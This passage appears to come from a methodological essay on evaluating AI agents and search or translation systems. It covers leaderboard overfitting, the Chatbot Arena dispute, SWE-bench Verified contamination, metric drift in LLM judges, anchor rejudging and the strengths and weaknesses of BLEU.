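A fixed set of opponents can hide an agent's strengths too. Suppose a negotiating agent is good at proposing trades that leave both sides better off. If the stored opponents can only haggle over price, they will reject its proposals, and it will score no better than an ordinary haggler.

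Search has two documented cases of an answer key with a single entry per question. In Cleverdon's first large test, only the paper each question was based on counted as correct. MS MARCO, a large set of Bing queries, usually has one marked passage per query. Craswell and colleagues warn against assuming that this passage is the best answer, but they found that results based on these passages correlated well with results based on NIST's much fuller judgments. They suspect this is because the passages came from Bing's own ranking, which used information that no participant had and so favored none of their methods. By analogy, tests based on one patch could rank agents fairly if the tests' quirks hurt all agents about equally, but probably not if one agent has learned to write code the way the patch's author does.

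Conversational search is closer to what agents do, because each answer affects what the user asks next and systems can take different paths. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, removed one team at a time from two TREC collections. In later turns of the conversation, the removed team had found more documents that no other team found, but fewer of them were relevant, so the missing judgments distorted the ranking less. Agents whose paths diverge over a long task may likewise differ mostly in their mistakes. If so, an answer key based on earlier solutions would do little harm.

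The parallel does not hold when people judge each agent's output as a whole. BASALT's assessors watched every new agent, and the Remote Labor Index's assessors open every deliverable, so no work counts as wrong merely because nobody looked at it. This requires new human judging for every new agent. The disadvantage to new systems arises only when evaluators turn old judgments or solutions into a rubric or test that grades new work automatically.

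Two other differences make the problem worse for agents. One missed document usually lowers a search engine's score on a topic only slightly, but a single unfair test can make an agent fail the whole task. A rubric can also overrate a new system, as the Remote Labor Index's early checklists did, whereas a pool can only underrate one. An agent that beats earlier results on a rubric may therefore not have done better work.

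Evaluators could still borrow the leave-one-group-out test. They would write a rubric from the solutions of all agent families but one, grade the excluded family with it, and check whether that family scores lower than it does under the full rubric. As with pools, finding no drop would mean little if all the families solve the task the same way.

Random sampling would also work. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 200 tasks, and assessors review a random 30 of its 120 failures. If 3 of those are valid solutions, the best estimate is that the tests wrongly failed 12 in total, with a standard error of about 6. The agent's pass rate would rise from 40 to 46 percent. Tests can also let bad work through, so the assessors would need to review a sample of its passes as well. They would also need to sample the older agents' passes and failures before comparing them with the new agent.

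## How do leaderboards come to mislead?

A leaderboard can mislead even when the judging is fair. A team may test many versions of a system and publish only the best score, or use the scores it gets back to fit its system to that particular test. Both practices cause leaderboard overfitting, a rise in test score that doesn't come from better performance. A team may also compare its system with a weak baseline, which makes ordinary results look like progress even though the scores are accurate.

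### The best of twenty tries

Suppose a team builds 20 equally good variants of an agent and scores each on a benchmark with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, above the variants' true level.

Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points takes about 1,100 pass-or-fail tasks if the agents pass half of them. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points, so luck affects the scores much more.

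| Variants tried | Expected excess with 1,100 tasks (points) | Expected excess with 100 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 11.2 |

Luck inflates the winner's score less when variants pass and fail the same tasks, because they share much of their luck. If the variants truly differ, choosing the top scorer also finds a better agent. Suppose their true levels have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the noise in their scores. The winner of 20 will then score about 4 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. Retesting the winner on new tasks removes the other half, because it wasn't selected for its luck on those tasks.

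### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. It let some companies test many unreleased models under code names and publish only the score of the one they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year, and academic labs tested none.

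To measure the advantage, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between its two entries. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also said, correctly, that the margins of error of the two identical entries overlap. But picking the best-scoring variant turns this kind of noise into a higher score.

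The two sides disagree about how much higher. Singh and colleagues describe their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points with 10 variants and as about 50 points with 20. Arena objected that Singh's team had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena on the part of the gain that is due to luck alone. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the fewest Arena accepts, the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high.

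Larger gains require variants that voters actually prefer. Arena thinks it is good if its votes help companies find such variants, but a model can please voters without being more useful. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta's April 2025 leaderboard entry was a version customized for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer.

Battles also supply companies with data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30 percent. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an LLM judge had graded this test, so the evidence about human votes is indirect. Both sides have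 an interest in the dispute, since eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers, according to its *FAQ*.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats a score from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and logs changes to its methods. Companies can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw models, although Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on variants and permanent publication of every score. New votes correct a score inflated by luck, but slowly if Arena adds them to the old ones. With 1,000 votes before release and 2,000 afterwards, a third of the inflation would remain.

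### Tuning to the test, and the Ladder

A team can gain more than this by using each score to design its next submission. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, guards against this by splitting the test set into a public part and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all the test items without seeing the answers. During the competition they see only their scores on the public part, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking.

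The public leaderboard is still easy to fool. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and takes the majority answer for each item. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and these small advantages add up in the combined list. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 public items, the combined list would score about 61 percent on those items and 50 percent on any others. The excess over 50 percent grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public items.

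Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives participants less feedback:

1. The organizers choose a step size, for example 1 point.
2. When a team submits, they compute its score on the hidden answers.
3. If the score beats the team's displayed best by more than one step, they round it to the nearest step and display it as the new best.
4. Otherwise they display the old best again.

If a team's submissions score 71.3, 71.8, 70.2 and 72.4, the leaderboard shows 71, 71, 71 and 72. The team never learns that its second submission was better than its third, so it can't combine many tiny advantages.

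The proof relies on the feedback being able to lead a team to only a limited number of different submissions. With a step of 1 point, the display can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions a team makes, and each submission can depend only on what the team has already seen. If the test set is large enough, none of the possible submissions is likely to have a badly misleading score. For k submissions and n test examples, the error of the displayed best is at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Doubling the number of submissions hardly changes this bound, but it increases the excess from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard by 41 percent.

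Organizers may not know which step size to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically. A new submission must beat the best one so far by more than the standard error of the difference between them. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality with this version, the ranking barely changed, though there had also been little overfitting to prevent.

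The Ladder is much weaker when the test set is small. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues simulated 120 cases with 1,000 variables that predicted nothing, and used about a third of the cases for the public leaderboard. Their attack built a model one variable at a time, each time keeping the variable that had caused the last jump in the displayed score. After ten rounds, the model's error on the public leaderboard was about 0.4, although its expected error on new cases was about 1. They suggest blurring the displayed score by averaging it over random resamples of the test set. Teams can also get around the Ladder by opening extra accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same guarantee.

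### Less overfitting than feared

Attacks show what can happen, but most researchers aren't trying to cheat. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much damage ordinary use had done to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for almost a decade. They followed the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs, then tested old and new models on it.

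Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, far more than the 1 point or so that chance could explain, but the order of the models hardly changed. Overfitting to the old photographs should have hurt the later models most, since they came after more years of tuning. Instead, the later models tended to lose slightly less, and each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the progress was real.

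*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the top submissions, overfitting usually accounted for less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people who consult the leaderboard only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last one are following the Ladder's rule voluntarily. A team that optimizes the public score directly can still be misled. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

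### Eleven scenarios

These reassuring results come mostly from large test sets. In the four Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examine most closely, the public part of the test set alone had about 3,000 to 530,000 items. Two of the outliers they discuss had very little test data. One had 90 public items, and the other had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, and many agent benchmarks are smaller. An agent's developers can also read the tasks and write instructions for specific ones, which nobody can do for thousands of photographs.

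In the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, teams improved agents that carry out industrial maintenance work, such as diagnosing faults and writing work orders. One track was for planning and the other for executing a fixed plan. All the agents used the same language model. Each team had up to 50 attempts and received six scores for each of the 11 public scenarios. After the deadline, the organizers ran each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios involving new types of equipment.

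*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) reports that public and hidden scores in the execution track correlated at −0.13. The public leader fell from 72.73 on the public score to 45.45 on the hidden one, equivalent to passing 5 scenarios instead of 8, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because only 13 teams were compared and a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5 would fit. With 11 scenarios, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 15 points, so chance alone could reorder most of the field. The average execution score hardly fell, from 54.55 to 53.15, which is evidence against widespread overfitting in that track. The average planning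 score fell by 11.3 points. Harder scenarios could cause a drop of that size, and so could picking the best of a few attempts when scores depend partly on luck.

The hidden test also had limited influence on the result because public scores counted twice as much. The winning team scored 45.45 on the hidden scenarios in both tracks, and the fourth-placed team scored higher in both. Another component, meant to count for 10 percent of the score, had almost no effect because the organizers had left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place.

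### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Developers can also fit a model to a test without looking at its leaderboard, if the answers are in the training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. OpenAI released it in 2024, after experts had removed faulty problems from an older benchmark, and it became a standard measure of coding agents. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

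The first was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The share would be lower among easier problems, but these 82 alone make up about a sixth of the benchmark. An agent that failed them all and solved everything else would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

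The other reason was contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions had been in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and gave the approximate version of the software that had introduced it.

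The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while a model that solves the problem independently may fail. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added, so readers can't correct old scores for it. The research organization Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and calls for more tasks that experts write privately.

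### Improvements that don't add up

Researchers can also report gains for years without any overall progress. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, collected results that search researchers had published on TREC collections since 1998. Dozens of experiments showed improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little evidence that search had become better.

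A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 publications. Only a handful of results on the classic search tasks beat the best automatic run originally submitted to TREC. Many new results in 2008 were below the median from a decade earlier. Terrier, a search engine that anyone could download, scored 0.248 on the TREC-7 collection, higher than all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

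Scores stagnated because researchers compared new systems with weak baselines. If one paper raises a score from 0.20 to 0.23, and the next starts again from 0.20 and reaches 0.22, both report a gain even though the second doesn't improve on the first. A significance test doesn't help, since it only confirms that the new system beats the weak baseline. Missing judgments probably explain little of the stagnation, since filling them in barely changed the TREC-8 ranking. Scores did keep rising on one TREC web search task.

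The habit persisted. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) surveyed results on another TREC collection and again found no upward trend; the best scores were a decade old. Lin (2018) contrasts search with language processing, where papers usually reproduce a table of the best earlier results and add their own. Such a table works as a leaderboard and makes a weak baseline obvious, but a public leaderboard also gives teams more opportunity for selection and tuning.

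Putting a simple baseline on the leaderboard also helps. In the planning track of the maintenance competition, an entry with only cosmetic changes to the organizers' starter code scored 72.73 on the public scenarios, tying for first place with entries whose prompts were many times longer.

### What the campaigns do, and what it costs

TREC's procedure makes selection and tuning difficult. TREC uses new topics each year and releases no scores before the deadline, so teams cannot tune their systems to the test, and their training data cannot contain the judgments. Each team can submit a few runs, about three on average in TREC-8, and the best of three equally good runs will still score a little too high. But teams gain less from a lucky first place because they discuss the results at a workshop and are not allowed to advertise them.

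Fresh topics require a new round of judging every year, and scores on them are not comparable between years. A team that wants to know whether a change worked may have to wait a year for the next blind test, so in the meantime researchers reuse old collections, on which they can tune as much as they like. All the results in Armstrong and colleagues' survey come from such reuse, as do the signs that developers had fitted their systems to the 2019 assessors' opinions. The advertising ban also gives companies that want publicity less reason to take part.

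Honest scores don't guarantee progress either. Armstrong, Moffat and Webber ran the same five public search systems on nine TREC collections dating from 1994 to 2005 so that they could compare results across years. They found no overall improvement in the median or the best TREC runs.

Blind testing is harder to keep up for agents. A company that runs its own model receives every task evaluators send to it, as Singh and colleagues point out for Arena's prompts. A task may therefore stay hidden only until its first use, and replacing it takes far more work than writing a new search topic. Hiding tasks also doesn't stop teams from tuning to the judge, which is easier if the judge is a language model they can query themselves.

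A less demanding arrangement is to let teams develop on public tasks, then run one chosen version of each agent on hidden tasks and rank the agents only by their scores on the hidden tasks. This removes the benefit of selection and tuning on the public tasks, but the hidden set still has to be large enough to measure scores precisely. Reducing the standard error from 15 points to 5 takes about 100 hidden tasks instead of 11.

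## How can a score keep its name and change its meaning?

Suppose the best agent on a benchmark scored 60 last year and this year's best scores 66. The tasks were hidden and each team entered one agent, so nobody tuned or selected an agent on the test tasks. The extra six points may still come from more lenient assessors, easier tasks, a new version of the scoring program or judge model, or a redesigned website that is easier for agents to use. Metric drift is a change over time in what a score means while its name stays the same.

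Drift matters most when people compare scores from different dates, as they must to find out whether agents are improving.

### Assessors who contradict themselves

TREC's collections contain many near-duplicate documents, such as mirrored web pages and newswire stories that an agency sent twice. One person normally judges all the documents for a topic, so duplicates show whether that person is consistent. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) and *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) compared the verdicts on such pairs. In the later and larger study, assessors contradicted themselves on 15 to 19 percent of the pairs in which they had called at least one document relevant. When they chose among three grades of relevance, the figure for the largest collection was 24 percent.

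TREC's files list documents in the order assessors saw them, so the number of documents between two duplicates is a rough measure of the time between their verdicts. In one web collection, this number averaged 457 for pairs with conflicting verdicts and 207 for the others. The difference was in the same direction in all five groups of collections and was statistically significant in three. Careless slips should be equally common at any distance, so the assessors' idea of relevance probably shifted as they worked. Seeing similar documents in between seemed to remind them of their earlier standard. For one set of topics, a different team had found documents by running repeated searches, which tends to bring duplicates close together. Only 8 percent of that team's duplicate pairs had conflicting verdicts, compared with 16 percent under TREC's procedure.

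To see whether the shift affects rankings, Sanderson and colleagues split each topic's relevant documents into those judged early and those judged late, then ranked 60 runs on each half. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.493, so about a quarter of the pairs of runs changed order. When they split the documents at random, tau averaged 0.752, and about an eighth of the pairs changed order. Scholer and colleagues repeated the test on eight TREC rounds and found tau values from 0.40 to 0.70. In six of the rounds, tau was far below its value for random halves.

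Part of this effect may come from the documents rather than the assessors. The news collections are sorted by source, so the early half might be mostly Associated Press stories and the late half mostly *Los Angeles Times* articles. Some systems may do better on one source than the other. The duplicates are good evidence that assessors' standards shift, but the split rankings can't show how much the shift matters.

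If an assessor watches all of one agent's videos in the first week and all of another's in the third, any shift in the assessor's standards favors one of them. Showing the videos in random order prevents this within a round, but not between rounds a year apart.

### Different tests and programs under one name

BLEU, the best-known automatic metric for translation, counts how many short word sequences a system's output shares with a human translation. Before counting, a program has to split both texts into words, a step called tokenization. If the human translation contains "rich-text" and the system wrote "rich text", the two match only if the program splits words at hyphens.

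Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one system from WMT's 2017 round in several common ways. The system's German-to-English output scored 31.2 with a widely used tokenizer and 33.0 with WMT's official scoring script. Across 12 translation directions, the choice of method changed the score by about 1 point on average and as much as 1.8. Ignoring capital letters raised scores further. Many papers reported improvements smaller than these differences, and for four of seven well-cited papers, Post could not determine which method the researchers used. A team that changed its tokenizer between two papers could therefore report an improvement even if its translations were the same.

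The test material can differ too. WMT's 2014 English-to-German test set exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, because the organizers removed faulty data for the evaluation and restored it afterwards. Many researchers didn't know this and never said which version they had used. The number of human translations also affects the score. On a 2017 English-to-Finnish test set, the same system output scored 22.04 against one human translation and 25.25 against two.

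ROUGE, a family of similar metrics for summaries, has the same problem. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about cited papers, replaced one ROUGE package with another, and two of its scores rose by about 3 points. Only one of the packages reduced words to their stems by default, so that "judged" would match "judging". *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most left out settings needed to reproduce their scores, and that many used nonstandard packages with defects that produce incorrect scores.

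### New versions of the judge

An LLM judge can change much more abruptly than a scoring script. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and score them from 1 to 4, with a 3 or 4 meaning accept. On a sample of about two dozen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 82 percent. Opus 5.5, released about seven months later, accepted 12 percent of the same sample, and human reviewers accepted 31 percent. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share accepted fell by 52 points between an earlier and a later version of Opus. Telling both models that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers didn't help. Opus 4.6 accepted even more, and Opus 5.5's acceptance rate didn't change.

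The order of the papers changed much less. On 57 papers, the two versions' estimates of where each paper ranked among all submissions correlated at 0.73. Two runs of the same version agreed more closely, at 0.87 and 0.94. The newer model is not necessarily a worse reviewer. When Guo had the models' critiques rewritten in neutral language, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. A third model checked the weaknesses against the papers and judged a similar share of each version's to be justified. But an acceptance threshold that suited the old version would reject nearly everything under the new one.

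A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three downloadable models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor. The new Mistral model gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each. Depending on the model, switching versions replaced 37 to 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent. Much of that turnover was noise, since rerunning a single version also changes the selection, but the version change accounted for 12 to 35 percentage points of it.

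Essay scoring suggests how such a change could affect a trend. In Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*, a dozen models graded Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five version changes shifted the average score by 19 to 133 points. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' average drop by 133 points with no change in their writing. Sonnet 4 became unavailable during the study, after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade a set in English. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on search evaluation, warns that providers may update or retire judge models without notice.

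None of these studies used models to judge agents. By analogy, though, changing the judge would most affect benchmarks that report a pass rate, because a stricter judge can turn passes into failures even if the agents' ranking stays the same.

### Tasks that expire

An agent benchmark on live websites changes whenever the sites do. WebVoyager, a popular one, has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including flight and hotel bookings for dates that have now passed. Its creators have not kept it up to date, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes how other teams made their own changes to the tasks. Browser Use, which makes software for web agents, excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were merely difficult. Skyvern, which also makes web agents, rewrote tasks in ways that made them easier. For example, it lowered the rating required in a search for a cookie recipe from five stars to 4.5.

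Later studies made their own selections of tasks. *RMSWeb* (2026) used 588. *Back to Basics* (2026) used 536 and moved the dates of 64 booking tasks forward by three years. It states that its scores are not comparable with scores on the full set. The selection can affect the score more than the agent does. If an agent completes the same 450 tasks in each set, its success rate is 70 percent on the original 643 tasks, 77 percent on the 588 and 84 percent on the 536.

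Expired tasks are common elsewhere too. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47 percent of the existing web tasks it checked were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

A task's answer key can also go out of date while the task remains possible, which is harder to notice. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that the reference answers to 13 of 100 public tasks no longer matched the live site or relied on a different definition of the requested quantity. An agent that read the page correctly would be marked wrong on these tasks.

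*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) measures this kind of decay by replaying 246 recorded solutions on the online services the agents had used. No model takes part in the replay, so any difference must come from the services or the connection to them. The program could complete and classify 938 calls. Nearly all of the calls that differed from the recording still worked but returned a different result. These results probably understate breakage because they exclude another 320 calls that failed for unknown reasons.

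### Keeping something fixed

The simplest remedy is to record exactly what produced a score. Post released a program, SacreBLEU, that downloads the test set, does its own tokenization and prints a line listing every setting for researchers to copy into their papers. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, promises to log each change to a task as a new version and to archive the old ones. Evaluators can also fix the version of a judge model, but unless they can download the model, the version lasts only as long as the provider offers it. Nobody can fix the version of a live website, so *RMSWeb* ran all its models in the same period.

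Organizers can also keep one set of tasks secret and reuse it every year alongside new ones. NIST has used such a set, called a progress set, in its translation evaluations. The set has to stay secret for years, which is difficult when companies run their own models. Reusing the tasks also doesn't correct for changes in the assessors.

Running old systems on new tests avoids the need for secrecy. In TREC's early years, the developers of SMART, a search system from Cornell University, kept the version they entered each year and ran the different versions on every round's topics. Scores still varied with the difficulty of the topics, but within a round all the versions ran on the same ones. The fairest comparisons use topics newer than every version, since developers may have tuned later versions on older topics. Armstrong and colleagues' test of public search systems followed the same principle.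 Rerunning an old agent is harder because the model inside it may no longer be available.

LongEval, a shared task that CLEF has run since 2023, studies change over time. Its organizers collect documents and queries from a web search engine at different dates, and teams run the same system on each collection. A score may drop because the system is less suited to the newer data or because the later queries are harder. Running a fixed baseline on the same collections helps distinguish these causes.

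### Rejudging anchor items

When assessors or judge models may have changed, organizers can have the current ones rejudge some old outputs, called anchor items. Suppose agent A attempted 100 hidden tasks in 2025 and agent B attempts the same tasks in 2026. The organizers mix A's stored outputs with B's so that the 2026 assessors don't know which are old.

| | Score from 2025 assessors | Score from 2026 assessors |
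|---|---|---|
| Agent A's outputs from 2025 | 60 | 64 |
| Agent B's outputs from 2026 | – | 66 |

The published scores, 60 and 66, differ by 6 points. Four of those points must come from the assessors, because A's outputs gained 4 points without changing. Only the remaining 2 points can come from a better agent, and with 100 tasks a difference that small could easily be luck.

The estimate of the assessors' shift is uncertain too. If the change in a single output's score has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change over 100 outputs has a standard error of 20 ÷ √100 = 2 points. With 25 outputs, the standard error would be 4 points, as large as the shift.

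Anchors cannot show whether the tasks have changed. If the organizers had replaced the tasks in 2026, they would also need to run A on the new ones. Suppose the 2026 assessors give A 61 points and B 66 on the new tasks. The published gain of 6 points then combines a 4-point rise from more lenient assessors, a 3-point drop from harder tasks, and a 5-point rise because B is better than A.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this method for LLM judges by simulating a company that uses a judge to monitor its product and has the judge regularly rescore anchors, which are items with fixed human labels. When the judge became harsher and the product stayed the same, a monitor with 200 anchors, one rescored after every five ordinary items, correctly attributed the falling scores to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, it attributed them to the product in 48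 of 60 runs, because the alarm about falling scores went off before the anchors had provided enough evidence that the judge had changed.

A small sample is enough to detect a large shift. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to catch four of the five version changes. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays to detect.

Correcting for a shift is harder than detecting it. Subtracting 4 points from every score works only if the assessors' leniency has increased by the same amount for good and bad work. Zhang and Yang found that a new version of Gemma, another downloadable model, was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Anchors should therefore cover the whole range of quality. If the order of the anchors differs more between the old and new judges than between repeat runs of the same judge,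 Zhang and Yang recommend rescoring everything with the new judge or keeping the old one. They advise against using a judge that gives nearly every anchor the same score.

Even a perfect correction only restores the old standard, which may no longer be the right one. Assessors who have seen better agents may reasonably expect more, and a web page that impressed them in 2025 may look dated a few years later. Organizers can publish two scores, one on the original standard to measure progress and one on the current standard to show whether the work would satisfy people now.

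## What did machine translation gain and lose by adopting BLEU?

Unlike relevance judgments, judgments of translations can't be reused for new output, so researchers needed assessors again for every new version of a system. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed a program to score translations in place of assessors when developers needed quick or frequent scores. Nearly every paper on machine translation came to report BLEU scores, and many reported no other evaluation.

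### A sentence scored by hand

BLEU compares a translation with one or more human translations, called references. It counts matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, and calculates

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ × log pₙ).

Here pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference. Each sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" doesn't raise the score. The weights wₙ are normally 1/4 each, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the four shares. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the translation is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the translation.

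Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning".

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will not meet again on Monday morning | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| the committee will meet | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| the panel will next convene on Monday morning | 5/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 1 | 0 |

For the first translation, the product of the four shares is 0.127, and its fourth root is 0.60, which researchers usually multiply by 100 and report as 60 points. This translation gets the highest score even though it means the opposite of the reference. The second leaves out half the sentence. The third is a good paraphrase, but it scores zero because it has no four-word sequence in common with the reference, and one zero share makes the whole product zero.

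Real evaluations are less extreme, because BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set before dividing. Some of the unfairness also cancels out when every system translates the same sentences. But a system that often paraphrases will still tend to score lower than one that happens to use the reference's wording. More references reduce the problem by covering more wordings, but they require more human translation.

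### Feedback in seconds

Papineni and colleagues pointed out that human evaluations took weeks or months, while developers needed to check the effect of changes every day. Human evaluation still takes a lot of labor. The annotation times that Kocmi and colleagues report for WMT's 2025 round add up to about 2,100 hours for 14 language pairs. A laptop can calculate BLEU for the same translations in seconds, so a team can try a dozen ideas in a day and drop the bad ones.

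Automatic scoring also made a new way of building systems possible. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003), Franz Och showed how to set a system's internal weights by searching for the values that score best on a metric such as BLEU. The search compares too many candidate translations for human judges to score. This method soon became a routine step in building translation systems.

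Automatic scoring can cover languages for which no campaign could hire enough assessors. WMT's 2025 round included 15 language pairs scored only by metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, used LLM judges to score translations in all 1,056 directions among 33 languages.

None of this proves that BLEU made translation improve faster. Larger training sets and neural networks arrived in the same two decades, and we can't compare translation with a similar field that had no metrics. Still, developers could hardly have tuned these systems without some automatic score.

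### The case against BLEU

The original evidence for BLEU was good but sparse. Papineni and colleagues compared five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of English speakers and at 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. Any measure that separated human translations from the machine output of 2002 would have done well on this test.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) described a failure of BLEU in NIST's 2005 Arabic-to-English evaluation. Assessors ranked one entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other entries came from statistical systems of similar design, most of them tuned to BLEU. Among those entries alone, BLEU accounted for 87 percent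 of the variation in how well assessors thought the meaning came through. Including the human-assisted entry lowered the figure to 14 percent. BLEU also greatly underrated Systran, a commercial system that translated by hand-written rules. The metric worked for comparing similar systems but could fail on a new approach, much as a pool of judged documents can.

An unusual system can also make a metric look better than it is. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that a few very weak systems had inflated the correlations that researchers cited in support of metrics. Suppose five good systems get 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 points from assessors and BLEU scores of 32, 30, 33, 34 and 30. The correlation is zero. Add one terrible system with 40 points from assessors and a BLEU score of 15, and the correlation rises to 0.97, although BLEU is still useless for choosing among the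 good systems. The paper advised researchers to stop using BLEU as the default metric and stop drawing important conclusions from small differences in any metric.

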